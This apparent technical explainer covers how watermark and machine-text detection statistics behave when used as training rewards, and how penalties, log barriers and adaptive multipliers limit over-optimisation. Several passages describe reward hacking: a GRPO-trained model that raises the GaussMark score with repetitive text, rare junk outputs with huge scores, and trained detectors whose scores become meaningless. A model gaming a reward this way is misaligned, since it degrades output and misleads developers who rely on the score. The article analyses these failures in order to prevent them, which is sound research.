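# Detection statistics as training objectives: over-optimisation and the penalties and barriers that limit it

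## What a detection statistic is, and what changes when a model is trained to raise it

A detection statistic is a number that a program computes from a text and compares with a threshold to decide whether the text has a given property. The main example in language modelling is watermark detection. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text that lets a company test whether its own model wrote it. Google's SynthID-Text is already used in a production assistant, and vLLM, a program for serving language models, marks every request in a watermarked deployment unless the request opts out, as *SOLO* (2026) notes. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out voluntary commitments on marking and detecting machine-made text, images, audio and video.

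Researchers normally compute the statistic only after a text is written. Some have instead made it a training objective, adjusting a model until its texts score higher. This can work very well, but when it fails, the score typically keeps rising after detection has almost stopped improving. These further increases can make the text repetitive or garbled, or make the detector's high scores meaningless.

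### Detection as a hypothesis test

Statisticians treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the text is unrelated to the watermark because its writer did not know the secret key. The detector rejects this hypothesis when its statistic passes the threshold. It can wrongly flag an unmarked text, which is a false positive, or miss a marked one. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) uses the standard definitions. A test has level α if its false positive rate is at most α, and its power is the probability that it flags a marked text. Experimental papers usually call power the true positive rate.

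Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so a true positive rate means little on its own. Researchers usually pick the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, then report the share of marked texts detected. The other common summary is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random marked text scores above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many marked texts when the false positive rate is kept low. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a watermark with an AUC of 0.981 had a true positive rate of only 76.2% at 1% false positives.

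*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list watermark. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Before this conversion, the watermarking program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. The model then samples the next token as usual, but green tokens are now somewhat more likely.

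The detector needs no access to the model. It rebuilds the lists from the text, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

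If T = 200 and γ = 0.5, unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A standard normal distribution has 1% of its mass above 2.33, and a text passes that threshold at 117 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues preferred a stricter threshold of 4, which corresponds to about three false positives in 100,000 texts.

| Green tokens out of 200 | z | What it corresponds to |
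|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Expected count in unmarked text |
| 117 | 2.40 | Passes the 1% threshold of 2.33 |
| 129 | 4.10 | Passes the stricter threshold of 4 |
| 159.5 | 8.41 | Average marked text in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test at δ = 2 |
| 200 | 14.1 | Every token green |

The 1% figure assumes that each token falls on the green list independently, which makes the count binomial and close to normal for long texts, as *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. Repetition in real text breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the name appears, so a human article that uses the name often can score high without a watermark. For 200-token texts at γ = 0.5, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more false positives than the z-test's nominal rate predicts.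 *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) likewise reports that the z-scores of unmarked model text depart from the standard normal curve. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw at most one false positive in any run of about 500 texts, but they used stricter thresholds.

Many experimenters therefore set the threshold from data. *Token-Specific Watermarking with Enhanced Detectability and Semantic Coherence for Large Language Models* (Huo, Somayajula and colleagues, 2024) sets it so that 1% of human-written passages have z-scores above it. For some statistics, using data is the only option. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) scores a text by how much more likely it is under the marked model than under the original one. The typical value of that ratio on unmarked text varies with the text's source, so no single null distribution can give the threshold.

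### Why train on the statistic, and how

The green-list watermark acts during sampling, outside the model. That suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and control the sampling. A developer can supply the watermarking code with the model, but users can simply not run it, as Elhassan, Orvieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?* *SAME* (2026) describes the same dependence on whoever controls inference. For a signal to remain when users control sampling, it has to be in the weights. The first draft of the European code suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*.

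A signal can also be put into a model without optimising the statistic. Bakshi and colleagues add a specially designed offset to the model's final layer, and other researchers have trained a new model to imitate the outputs of a watermarked one. Training on the statistic is more direct, because the optimiser can search for any weight changes that raise the score. Bakshi and colleagues object that such methods need a lot of computing and have objectives that are hard to tune.

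There are two ways to do the training. With gradients, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the score, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The score must vary smoothly for this to work, and a count of green tokens does not. Huo and colleagues therefore replace the count G with the sum, over all positions, of the probability that the next token is green, and use the negative of the resulting relaxed z-score as the loss. *Learning to Watermark* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar relaxation. Both groups train small networks to steer the watermark instead of training the language model itself, and both balance the z-score against a second objective for preserving meaning.

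*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers first train a reward model to predict human preferences, then sample outputs from the language model, score them with the reward model, and optimise the language model on those scores. A detection statistic can take the reward model's place because reinforcement learning needs only the score. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, samples several outputs for the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each output's score. It usually also divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. The update makes above-average outputs more likely and below-average ones less likely.

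Zhao and colleagues trained with GRPO. Their main reward was the GaussMark statistic, which measures how well a text lines up with a secret random change to the model's weights. They also tried the green-list z-score as a reward, and the model trained on it with a quality penalty reached a true positive rate of 90.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

### From 117 green tokens to 200

A detector gives a yes-or-no answer. At the 1% threshold, the 117th green token changes that answer, and further green tokens don't affect it. An objective that rewards z keeps rewarding green tokens past that threshold, because each one adds 0.14 to z, whether it is the 101st or the 200th.

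When the z-score is the reward, GRPO compares each response's z-score with the group average and doesn't use the detection threshold. Suppose the model writes four responses to a prompt, with z-scores of 2.5, 3, 4 and 6.5. All four pass the 1% threshold of 2.33, but their average is 4, so the update makes the first two less likely and the last one more likely. If the next group averages 5, the update will make a response with a z-score of 4 less likely.

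Each additional green token also does more harm to the text than the last. Where several next words would do equally well, the model can pick a green one without making the text worse. Once it has used up those places, it can only add green tokens where the language leaves little choice. After "Barack", for example, the next token is nearly always "Obama", and with γ = 0.5 there is an even chance that "Obama" is red. Each extra green token still raises z by the same amount, so at some point the harm outweighs the gain, but z does not show where that happens.

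Detection saturates early as the watermark strength δ increases. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments with 200-token texts and γ = 0.5, raising δ from 1 to 2 lifted the share of watermarked texts above z = 4 from 76.7% to 98.4%. Raising δ from 2 to 5 added a further 1.2 percentage points. At high strength the model samples only green tokens, which degrades the text, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

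Some green tokens beyond 117 are useful because they let a text pass even after editing. If one green token is swapped for a red one in a text with exactly 117, z drops to 2.26, below the threshold. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier watermark for this fragility. A text with 159 green tokens can lose 42 of them and still pass. Texts also differ from one another, so if the average marked text only just passed, a large share would fail. How much surplus is useful depends on how heavily people will edit the text and how much quality the developer is willing to give up, neither of which z measures.

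### Measuring what the text loses

The calculation also needs a number for text quality, and the usual measures are based on surprise. If a model gives a token probability p, the token's surprise is −ln p. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over a text's tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 5 means the average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among five equally likely tokens. Researchers measure the trained model's cross-entropy on human text to see whether it still predicts ordinary language. They also measure a separate model's perplexity on the trained model's output to see whether that output looks ordinary.

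KL divergence compares two probability distributions directly:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x, and the order of P and Q matters. Suppose human writers complete a certain phrase with "big" half the time and "large" half the time, while a trained model writes "big" 90% of the time and "large" 10%. The divergence is 0.51 with the human distribution first and 0.37 with the model's first. If the model stops using "large" altogether, the divergence with the human distribution first becomes infinite, because humans still use a word to which the model assigns zero probability. With the model's distribution first, it rises only to ln 2, or 0.69. A model that collapses onto a narrow set of phrasings can therefore incur an unlimited penalty in one order and a modest one in the other.

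Cross-entropy on human text is the human-first divergence plus the uncertainty in the human choice itself. In the 90% example, it is 1.20, made up of a divergence of 0.51 and an uncertainty of 0.69. Training cannot change the uncertainty, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. Reinforcement learning usually uses the model-first direction.

Low perplexity on the model's output is weak evidence of good text unless someone has also checked for repetition. If the model always writes "big", a judging model that assigns both words equal probability gives that choice a perplexity of 2, the same as it gives the human mixture. Repetition can even lower perplexity, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. When Zhao and colleagues sampled from a watermarked model with less randomness, perplexity fell from 5.04 to 3.91, while the rate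 of duplicate three-token sequences rose from 0.03 to 0.07.

### Two forms of degeneration

Over-optimisation means raising a score past the point where the quality it was meant to serve begins to fall. Raising it further eventually leads to a degenerate region, a set of outputs or model settings that score very high but have lost the quality or meaning that should come with a high score. Either the text can deteriorate or the detector can stop working properly.

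A model can raise z by ruining its text, for example by repeating a single token. With γ = 0.5, about half the tokens in the vocabulary are green when they follow themselves, and a text that repeats one of them 200 times gets the maximum z of 14.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once, mainly to protect human writers from false positives. Under that rule, the same text has a z of 1. The rule blocks this shortcut, but a model trained to raise z still has an incentive to find others.

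Trained models tend to produce less absurd text. Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on an unmarked model with the GaussMark statistic as the reward and only a weak penalty for poor text. The run succeeded at detection, with a true positive rate of 95.2% at 1% false positives, but the rate of duplicate three-token sequences rose from 0.04 to 0.16 and perplexity rose from 4.92 to 6.21. They regard the result as consistent with reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend.

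The other possibility is that the text stays readable but the detector stops measuring what it should. Training only the writer cannot change the false positive rate of a fixed watermark test, because human texts score the same before and after training. Zhao and colleagues rely on this to show that their test keeps its significance level, since the key, the formula and the reference model behind the statistic do not change. The guarantee no longer holds if training also changes the detector. Elhassan and colleagues train a writer together with a second model, and both models are used to compute the Binoculars score, a ratio that they describe as having "unlimited upside". Suppose this kind of training raises the scores of marked texts from around 1 to around 10, and raises the scores of human texts by the same amount. If the two sets of scores then overlap completely, the average score is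 ten times what it was, but the AUC is 0.5. Reading the outputs would not reveal the problem, but scoring a fresh set of unmarked texts with the trained detector would.

A fixed detector can also become unreliable when a model is trained to raise its score, if the score only estimates the property of interest. For example, a reward model's score predicts what people would prefer, and a language model can learn to write text that raises the score but that people do not prefer. Counting green tokens avoids this problem because the green tokens are the watermark, so a text full of them is marked however badly it reads.

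## How penalties, barriers and constraints limit an objective

To stop training before the text deteriorates, a developer has to include text quality in the objective alongside the score. Let S be the score, L a measured loss of quality (such as the rise in the model's cross-entropy on human text) and c the largest L the developer will accept. Training then maximises S combined with a term that depends on L. The result depends on the shape of that term and on what L measures.

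### Five devices

The simplest device is a penalty with a fixed weight w. The program maximises

S − wL

Each unit of lost quality lowers the score by w units, however much quality has already been lost. The formula does not include the limit c, so the developer has to find, by trial and error, a weight at which training happens to stop near c.

A quadratic penalty can leave the model alone until it passes the limit:

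S − w · max(0, L − c)²

Because the excess is squared, a small excess adds almost nothing to the penalty, but the penalty grows quickly as the excess increases. Zeng and Zhang (2018), in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization*, call this an exterior penalty because it acts only outside the permitted region. They note that the best solution under such a penalty often lies outside the region and approaches the limit only as w becomes very large.

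An exponential penalty has some effect everywhere:

S − w · exp(L − c)

The penalty is less than w below the limit, equals w at the limit, and grows by a factor of 2.7 with each further unit of L. It is finite at any given L, so a large enough gain in score can outweigh it.

A logarithmic barrier removes that possibility:

S + (1/t) · ln(c − L)

The quantity c − L is the slack, the quality loss still allowed. As the slack shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without bound, so no finite gain in score can offset reaching c. When L exceeds c, the logarithm is undefined. A large t makes the term nearly flat over most of the permitted region and very steep at the edge. This is a barrier in the strict sense, though some writers use the word more loosely, as Elhassan and colleagues do for the finite penalties in their Binoculars work.

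The remaining device states the constraint L ≤ c outright and lets the program find the weight. The program maximises

S − λ(L − c)

and after each update changes the multiplier λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(L − c))

where η is a step size. When L is above the limit, λ rises and quality loss becomes more expensive. When L is below the limit, λ falls. In effect this is a fixed-weight penalty whose weight the program keeps correcting.

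### One example, five answers

Suppose the score is a single number x, the quality loss is x²/2 and the limit on that loss is 0.5. Without a penalty, training would increase x indefinitely. The loss reaches 0.5 at x = 1, so training should stop there.

Each device in effect subtracts p from the objective for one more unit of quality loss. Raising x slightly adds to the quality loss at a rate of x, so it lowers the objective at a rate of px while also raising it at a rate of 1. Training stops when these rates are equal, at x = 1/p. The correct value of p in this example is 1, and the devices differ in how close they come to it.

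A fixed weight of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1 for each unit of loss, however large the loss is. Training stops at x = 10, where the loss is 50, a hundred times the limit. A weight of 1 would have given exactly the right answer, but choosing it would have required knowing that answer in advance.

An exponential penalty of weight 0.1 has slope p = 0.1 · exp(L − 0.5) with respect to L. The slope is only 0.1 at the limit, so x keeps increasing past 1. The slope rises with x, and x stops at about 2.04, where px = 1.

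The derivative of the quadratic penalty with respect to L is 2w(L − c), which is zero at the limit. If raising the score still brings any gain there, training must therefore stop slightly past the limit. With w = 10, the stopping condition becomes x³ − x = 0.1, which gives x ≈ 1.05.

The log barrier keeps the solution inside the constraint, with L below c. Its penalty rises with L at a rate of 1/(t(c − L)). With t = 10, the condition for the optimum becomes x² + 0.2x − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is 0.905. Raising t to 100 moves the solution to 0.990.

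The adaptive multiplier can settle only where L equals c, which means λ = 1 and x = 1. Suppose λ starts at 0.5, η is 0.5, and the model reaches the best x for each λ before the next correction. Then x takes the values 2, 0.80, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.95, and slowly approaches 1. The model far exceeds the limit at first, then keeps x lower than the limit allows for some time.

| Device | Setting | Price where training stops | x | Quality loss | x if the score counts ten times as much |
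|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | w = 0.1 | 0.10 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Exponential | w = 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.04 | 2.09 | 2.85 |
| Quadratic beyond the limit | w = 10 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 1.32 |
| Log barrier | t = 10 | 1.10 | 0.905 | 0.41 | 0.990 |
| Adaptive multiplier | Settles at λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The last column replaces the score x with 10x and keeps every setting the same. This test is more realistic because nobody knows in advance how many points of a z-score a given loss of quality is worth, and that number can change during training. With the fixed weight, x grows tenfold. The barrier still keeps x within its limit, and the multiplier rises to 10, which returns x to 1.

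The order of the finite penalties in the table depends partly on the weights chosen for them. A quadratic penalty with a weight of 0.1 would stop the optimisation at 2.31, later than the exponential penalty does, and an exponential penalty with a weight of 1 would stop it at exactly 1.

### The log barrier in practice

In *IPO* (Interior-point Policy Optimization), Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) used the log barrier to train simulated robots to earn reward while keeping some cost below a limit. They added one logarithmic term to the objective for each constraint. They proved that if the best solution lies strictly inside the permitted region, the gap between the barrier's optimum and the true optimum is at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. In the example above, the bound is 0.1 and the actual gap is 0.095.

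In one task, a robot collected apples while avoiding bombs, with a limit of one bomb per game on average. The robot trained with the barrier hit about 0.25 bombs per game. With a rival method, constrained policy optimisation, the number rose from about 0.8 before training to about 1. Both robots collected nearly as much reward as robots trained without the limit. Raising t increased both reward and cost and slowed training.

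The barrier works only from a feasible start, meaning a model that already respects the limit. If training in the example began at x = 1.2, the slack would be −0.22, which has no logarithm. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, assume a known safe starting point and note that without one, no method could respect the limits throughout learning. When the limit is on a language model's loss of quality, the model before training is a feasible start, because it has lost nothing and any c above zero gives it some slack. If the barrier instead enforces a minimum watermark score, an unmarked model is not a feasible start because its score is below the minimum.

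The barrier's gradient becomes very large near the edge. In the example with t = 10, the barrier pushes x back with a force of 1 at x = 0.905, about 10 at 0.99 and about 100 at 0.999. With a gradient this large, an ordinary step size can move the model across the whole permitted region. An update that starts well inside the region can also cross the edge. At x = 0.5, the gradient of the whole objective is 0.87, and a step size of 0.6 takes x to 1.02.

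Noise makes this worse, because a reinforcement learning program has to estimate the slack from samples and then divide by the estimate to get the gradient. The number of samples that Ni and Kamgarpour need for an accurate gradient grows with the inverse fourth power of the slack, so halving the slack requires sixteen times as many. They avoid overshooting by recalculating the step size from the estimated slack at every update, and prove that their method then stays within the limits with high probability. The 2019 method also stayed within the limits in their gridworld test, but they had to tune its step size by hand.

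A larger comparison in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) was less favourable to the 2019 barrier method. It tested twelve methods on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Late in training, the barrier method's average cost exceeded the limit in eight tasks, ranging from 25.6 to 34.7. A standard adaptive-multiplier method exceeded the limit in four tasks, and the paper's proposed method in none. An exact log barrier cannot have its optimum beyond the limit, so the likely causes are the estimated costs and finite update sizes described above. Several of the excesses were small, and new methods commonly do well in their designers' own comparisons. Still, the results show that training with a barrier does not guarantee that the model will stay within the limit.

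Multipliers have a different weakness, which is delay. The multiplier rises only after the model has broken the limit, and by the time it is high enough, the model may already be moving back within the limit. Training can therefore swing between breaking the limit and staying further inside it than necessary. Liu and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Belouadah and colleagues address the delay by adding a quadratic penalty beyond the limit to the ordinary multiplier. The penalty takes effect as soon as the model crosses the limit, while the multiplier enforces the limit over the long run. They also weaken the penalty where the constrained quantity responds sharply to changes in the model's weights, which reduces overshooting.

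### Why a limit on human-text loss may not be enough

All five devices act on L, so they cannot prevent damage that L does not measure. If L is the loss on human text, it increases only slightly when a model usually writes normally but occasionally produces junk. The argument below is a mathematical derivation, not an experimental result.

Let P be the original model. Suppose training produces a model Q that imitates P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise writes junk with a very high score. A language model can do this through its first token: with probability ε it opens with a token that human texts never start with, and goes on to write junk. For any human text h,

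Q(h) ≥ (1 − ε) P(h)

Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln Q(h) ≤ −ln P(h) − ln(1 − ε)

The loss on a whole human text therefore rises by at most −ln(1 − ε) nats (units of surprise measured with natural logarithms), which is about ε when ε is small. If 1% of outputs are junk, the rise is at most about 0.01 nats per text, or 0.00005 nats per token in a 200-token text, which is small enough for ordinary evaluation noise to hide.

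A few junk outputs can greatly raise the average score. If 1% of outputs are junk scoring 10,000 and the rest are normal text scoring 3, the average is about 103, and nearly all of it comes from the junk. If junk scores are unbounded, so is the average, however small ε is. Replacing a penalty with a strict barrier makes no difference, because L is still far from the limit, where the barrier has little effect.

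KL divergence with the model's distribution first is much more sensitive to junk. If all the junk is a single sequence j that the original model would almost never write, then

KL(Q‖P) ≈ (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) + ε ln(ε / P(j))

Suppose j has 200 tokens and the original model assigns each a surprise of 10 nats, for a total of 2,000. With ε = 0.01, the divergence is about 19.9 nats per text, roughly 2,000 times the increase in human-text loss. It is this large because this direction of the divergence averages over the texts the trained model writes, which include the junk.

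The protection is weaker if the junk is predictable, as repeated phrases are. If its total surprise is only 60 nats, the divergence falls to about 0.54. Training that balances score against this divergence will favour the junk with the least surprise under the original model.

Even a hard limit on KL(Q‖P) does not fully prevent over-optimisation. A limit of 1 nat per text would restrict the 2,000-nat junk to about one output in 2,000, but if the score has no upper bound, those rare outputs could still dominate the average. Whether a KL penalty can restrain a learned reward with occasional huge errors also depends on how high an output scores compared with how improbable it is.

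A watermark also needs some divergence to be detectable at all. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, proved that for any detector, the false positive rate on the original model's text plus the share of marked texts missed is at least

1 − √(1 − exp(−K))

where K is the divergence per text, with the marked model first. At K = 1 this is 0.205, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most about 80% of marked texts. Green lists use far more divergence than this minimum. In one of the settings that Cai and colleagues tested, which caught 99% of marked texts at a false positive rate below one in 10,000, the divergence was 0.34 nats per token, or 68 nats over 200 tokens. A developer who allowed that much would also be allowing the 2,000-nat junk in about 3% of outputs, if training spent the whole allowance on it.

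How much this matters in practice depends on the statistic. The green-list z-score has a maximum of √(T(1 − γ)/γ), which is 14.1 for 200 tokens at γ = 0.5 and 24.5 at γ = 0.25. Junk in 1% of outputs can therefore add at most 0.14 to the average z at γ = 0.5. A model gains much more by using extra green tokens in all its texts, but that does raise the loss on human text, because it makes the red tokens there less probable. The maximum grows with the square root of the length, so the developer has to limit length as well.

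A classifier's probability cannot exceed 1, but the log-odds computed from it have no maximum. The log-likelihood ratio that Bakshi and colleagues use is limited only by how improbable the text is under the original model. The Binoculars score has no upper limit either.

The training algorithm can also limit the effect of a huge score. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of scores within a group of eight, a single high-scoring junk output gets a weight of √7, or about 2.65, if the other seven scores are equal. The weight is the same whether the junk scored 100 or 10,000, but the update still makes the junk more likely each time it appears. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs that the model already produces occasionally, so training may not find this kind of mixture even if a limit permits it.

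### Choosing what to bound

Loss on human text is a good guard against forgetting and requires only a collection of human writing, but it is weak against the rare junk just described.

Distance from a reference model covers what the trained model writes, but the training program has to keep the reference model available to score those outputs. The developer also has to choose the reference model, as in MarkTune. A reference model that changes during training gives much less protection. Zeng and Zhang put a log barrier on the change in a model's behaviour between one round of updates and the next, to make training more efficient. The barrier keeps each change small, but many small changes in the same direction can still take the model far from where it started.

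Cai and colleagues turned the usual problem round. They minimised the divergence from the original model and put the constraint on the score, requiring the watermark to raise the average probability of a green token by at least Δ. Their method works while the model is generating text and doesn't train it, but it shows clearly how an adaptive multiplier behaves. They proved that for any value of the multiplier, the best watermark strength δ is that same value. The program therefore uses the multiplier as δ, checks how far the green probability rose at each token, and corrects:

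δ ← δ + η(Δ − rise)

Suppose the required rise in green probability, Δ, is 0.3 and δ is currently 2. If green and red tokens are equally likely, the green probability rises by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88. This is more than required, so δ falls. If the model is almost certain of a red token and the green probability is only 0.01, it rises by 0.06, to 0.07. This is less than required, so δ increases.

On news text with Llama-3-8B, this adaptive rule at Δ = 0.3 caught 99% of marked texts at the same strict false positive rate. A constant δ of 5 with γ = 0.7 also caught 99%, at almost the same divergence (0.35 nats per token against 0.34). The adaptive rule barely improved on a well-chosen constant, but its detection varied less from prompt to prompt, and the best constant for one model was a poor choice for another.

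Requiring a minimum score can also damage the text. When Cai and colleagues raised Δ from 0.4 to 0.5, the divergence nearly doubled, from 0.57 to 1.1 nats per token, although detection was already at 100%. In predictable text, the program has to keep raising the multiplier δ to meet its target. They saw δ jump when the output began to repeat itself, and suggest using such jumps as a warning.

A limit on the change in weights requires neither human text nor sampled outputs. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, used one on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They fine-tuned it to produce a chosen picture, such as a QR code, when the prompt was a rare marker. The main training objective rewarded nothing except reproducing that picture, so they added a fixed-weight penalty:

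λ‖θ − θ̂‖₁

The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights, where θ̂ stands for the original weights and θ for the current ones. With λ = 0, the model's images for ordinary prompts became crude. A large λ kept the model close to the original, but its QR code would not scan. A value of 0.001 gave a working code and good ordinary images, judging by the samples shown. Finding that value still took trial and error, as it does with any fixed penalty coefficient. Distance in weights is also only a rough guide to behaviour, because a small change to some weights can do more harm than a large change to others.

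The most direct way to limit an unbounded score is to cap it. If the program rewards min(S, s), where s is a ceiling the developer chooses, then junk in a share ε of outputs contributes at most εs to the average. A cap also removes the incentive to raise the score beyond what detection needs. Under a cap of 2.5, GRPO would give a response with a z-score of 6.5 no more reward for detection than one with 2.5. The cap doesn't protect quality below the ceiling, so the developer still needs some limit on L.

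The method of Wang and colleagues has a brake but no cap. Their small network decides at each token whether to apply the green-list watermark, and the detector counts only the tokens that it selects. The detection part of their training loss contains

−a·z + b·(m − f(r))²

Here a and b are fixed weights, m is the network's decision on a scale from 0 to 1, r is the share of tokens marked so far, and f is a function that falls as r rises. The second term pulls m up when few tokens are marked and down when many are. The formula doesn't cap the z-score directly, but marking fewer tokens lowers its maximum. At γ = 0.25, for example, the maximum is 24.5 if the network marks all 200 tokens and 17.3 if it marks half of them.

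The texts that Wang and colleagues generated with OPT-6.7B had an average perplexity of 13.6, against 20.5 for the ordinary green-list watermark, and detection was close to perfect for both. It is unknown how much of that improvement came from the term in the training loss that limits the objective. In the closest test, they kept that term and removed a separate rule that adjusts the network's decision threshold during generation. At δ = 3, z fell from 12.67 to 12.44.

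One of their published samples has a higher z-score than the ordinary green-list sample for the same prompt (14.67 against 14.22) and a lower perplexity (15.22 against 20.85), but it is obviously repetitive, as in "fresh, affordable, fresh, handmade, affordable gifts".

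## A watermark trained on the Binoculars score

Unlike the green-list z-score, some detection statistics have no maximum. One is the score from Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text that compares the predictions of two language models. In work on the programme of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, Elhassan and colleagues trained both models to make one model's output easier for Binoculars to recognise. They concluded that a penalty they call a regularized barrier prevents over-optimisation. Their experiments do not establish this, mainly because every reported run includes the barrier. The trained detectors also caught almost nothing on Wikipedia and news text.

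### The original detector

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, wanted to detect machine text without training on examples of it. A simple way is to measure perplexity, because language models tend to choose likely words and human writers are less predictable. But perplexity also depends on the subject. After "1, 2, 3", the continuation "4, 5, 6" is easy to predict whoever writes it. If a model is asked to describe a capybara working as an astrophysicist, its text has very high perplexity when the detector scores it without the request. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem.

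Their solution is to compare the surprise of a text with the surprise to expect from a machine in the same place. They use two closely related models, which they call the observer (O) and the performer (P), and compute

B(s) = log PPL_O(s) / log XPPL_O,P(s)

The numerator is the log of the text's perplexity, which is the observer's average surprisal (negative log-probability) over the tokens of text s. The denominator is the log of the cross-perplexity. At each position, the program averages the performer's surprisal over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by the probability the observer assigns to it. It then averages the results over all positions. The actual next token affects the numerator at that position but not the denominator.

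The denominator equals the observer's uncertainty plus the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, with the observer's predictions as the first argument. Suppose the uncertainty is 2 nats per token and the divergence is 0.5. A text sampled from the observer has an average surprise of about 2, so it scores 2/2.5 = 0.8. A human text with an average surprise of 2.6 and the same denominator scores 1.04. Low scores therefore indicate machine text, and Hans and colleagues classify anything below 0.901 as machine-written.

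In the capybara example, GPT-4 wrote a paragraph with a log-perplexity of 2.20, which was high for both machine and human text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3. The subject was hard for the models to predict, but the paragraph's log-perplexity was still well below the denominator, so the detector correctly classified it as machine-written.

Two famous texts show the effect of the same adjustment and one of its limits. The US Constitution and Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" both have low log-perplexities, 0.67 and 1.12 respectively. The song's Binoculars score is 0.92, which is in the human range, but the Constitution's is 0.76, well inside the machine range. Models have memorised much of the Constitution, so they could easily have produced it.

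Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's output on several kinds of text, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Hans and colleagues tested only text from ordinary use. They explicitly made no promises about writers who try to change their score, and training a model on the score is an extreme case of this.

Researchers apply the formula differently in two ways that cause confusion later. Some reverse the sign so that high scores mean machine text, as *CrisisFake* (2026) does in a test on disaster-related social media posts. Researchers also differ on which model reads the text for the numerator. The formula above uses the observer, but Hans and colleagues used the performer, Falcon-7B-Instruct, in their main experiments.

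### How the ratio degenerates

The score can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. It can rise because the numerator grows or because the denominator shrinks:

| What changes | Average surprise of the text | Denominator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| The text becomes improbable to the observer | 50 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Both models become nearly certain of the same next token | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |

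A model can raise the numerator by writing nonsense. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated text from Llama-3.2-3B under 37 sampling settings. Raising the temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens, from 1.0 to 1.3 increased average perplexity from 38 to more than 14,000 and made the output nonsensical. The human texts used for comparison had an average perplexity of 14.3. Under some settings, the AUC of detectors that had been nearly perfect fell to 0.01, meaning they ranked nearly every machine text as more human than the human ones.

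With fixed models, however, nonsense raises the Binoculars score only by a limited amount. Hans and colleagues scored random sequences of tokens and got an average of about 1.35, against about 1 for human text. This is probably because a garbled context also makes both models' next-token predictions less certain, so the denominator grows along with the numerator. Much higher scores probably require changing the models.

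If training can change the observer, it can raise the score without changing the text. Suppose that at every position the performer gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another word 0.2, and that a text uses the two words in those proportions. If the observer makes the same predictions, the numerator and the denominator are both 0.50, so the score is 1. If only the observer then changes, so that it gives the likelier word 0.999 and the other 0.001, the score rises to 6.2. The numerator, which is the text's average surprise, rises to 1.38 because the observer now gives a fifth of the text's words a probability of only 0.001. The denominator falls to 0.22 because the observer now puts almost all its probability on the word that is also likelier under the performer. If the observer gives the less likely word a probability of one in a million, the score reaches 12.4.

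This observer is no better at detection, because the score of a human text that uses the two words in the same proportions also rises from 1 to 12.4. If the performer supplies the numerator instead, as in Hans and colleagues' experiments, changing the observer can raise the score in this example only to about 2.2, and any further increase must come from the performer or the text.

Training the score downwards is unsafe even though the score can't fall below zero. A model can lower its score by writing only text that the observer predicts easily. In Dubois and colleagues' data, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cut average perplexity to 2.6, and a measure of vocabulary variety fell to 28, compared with 95 for human text. Training can also make the two models' predictions differ more, which raises the denominator. If it rises from 2.5 to 20 while the text's surprise stays at 2, the score drops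 to 0.1, again with no change in the text.

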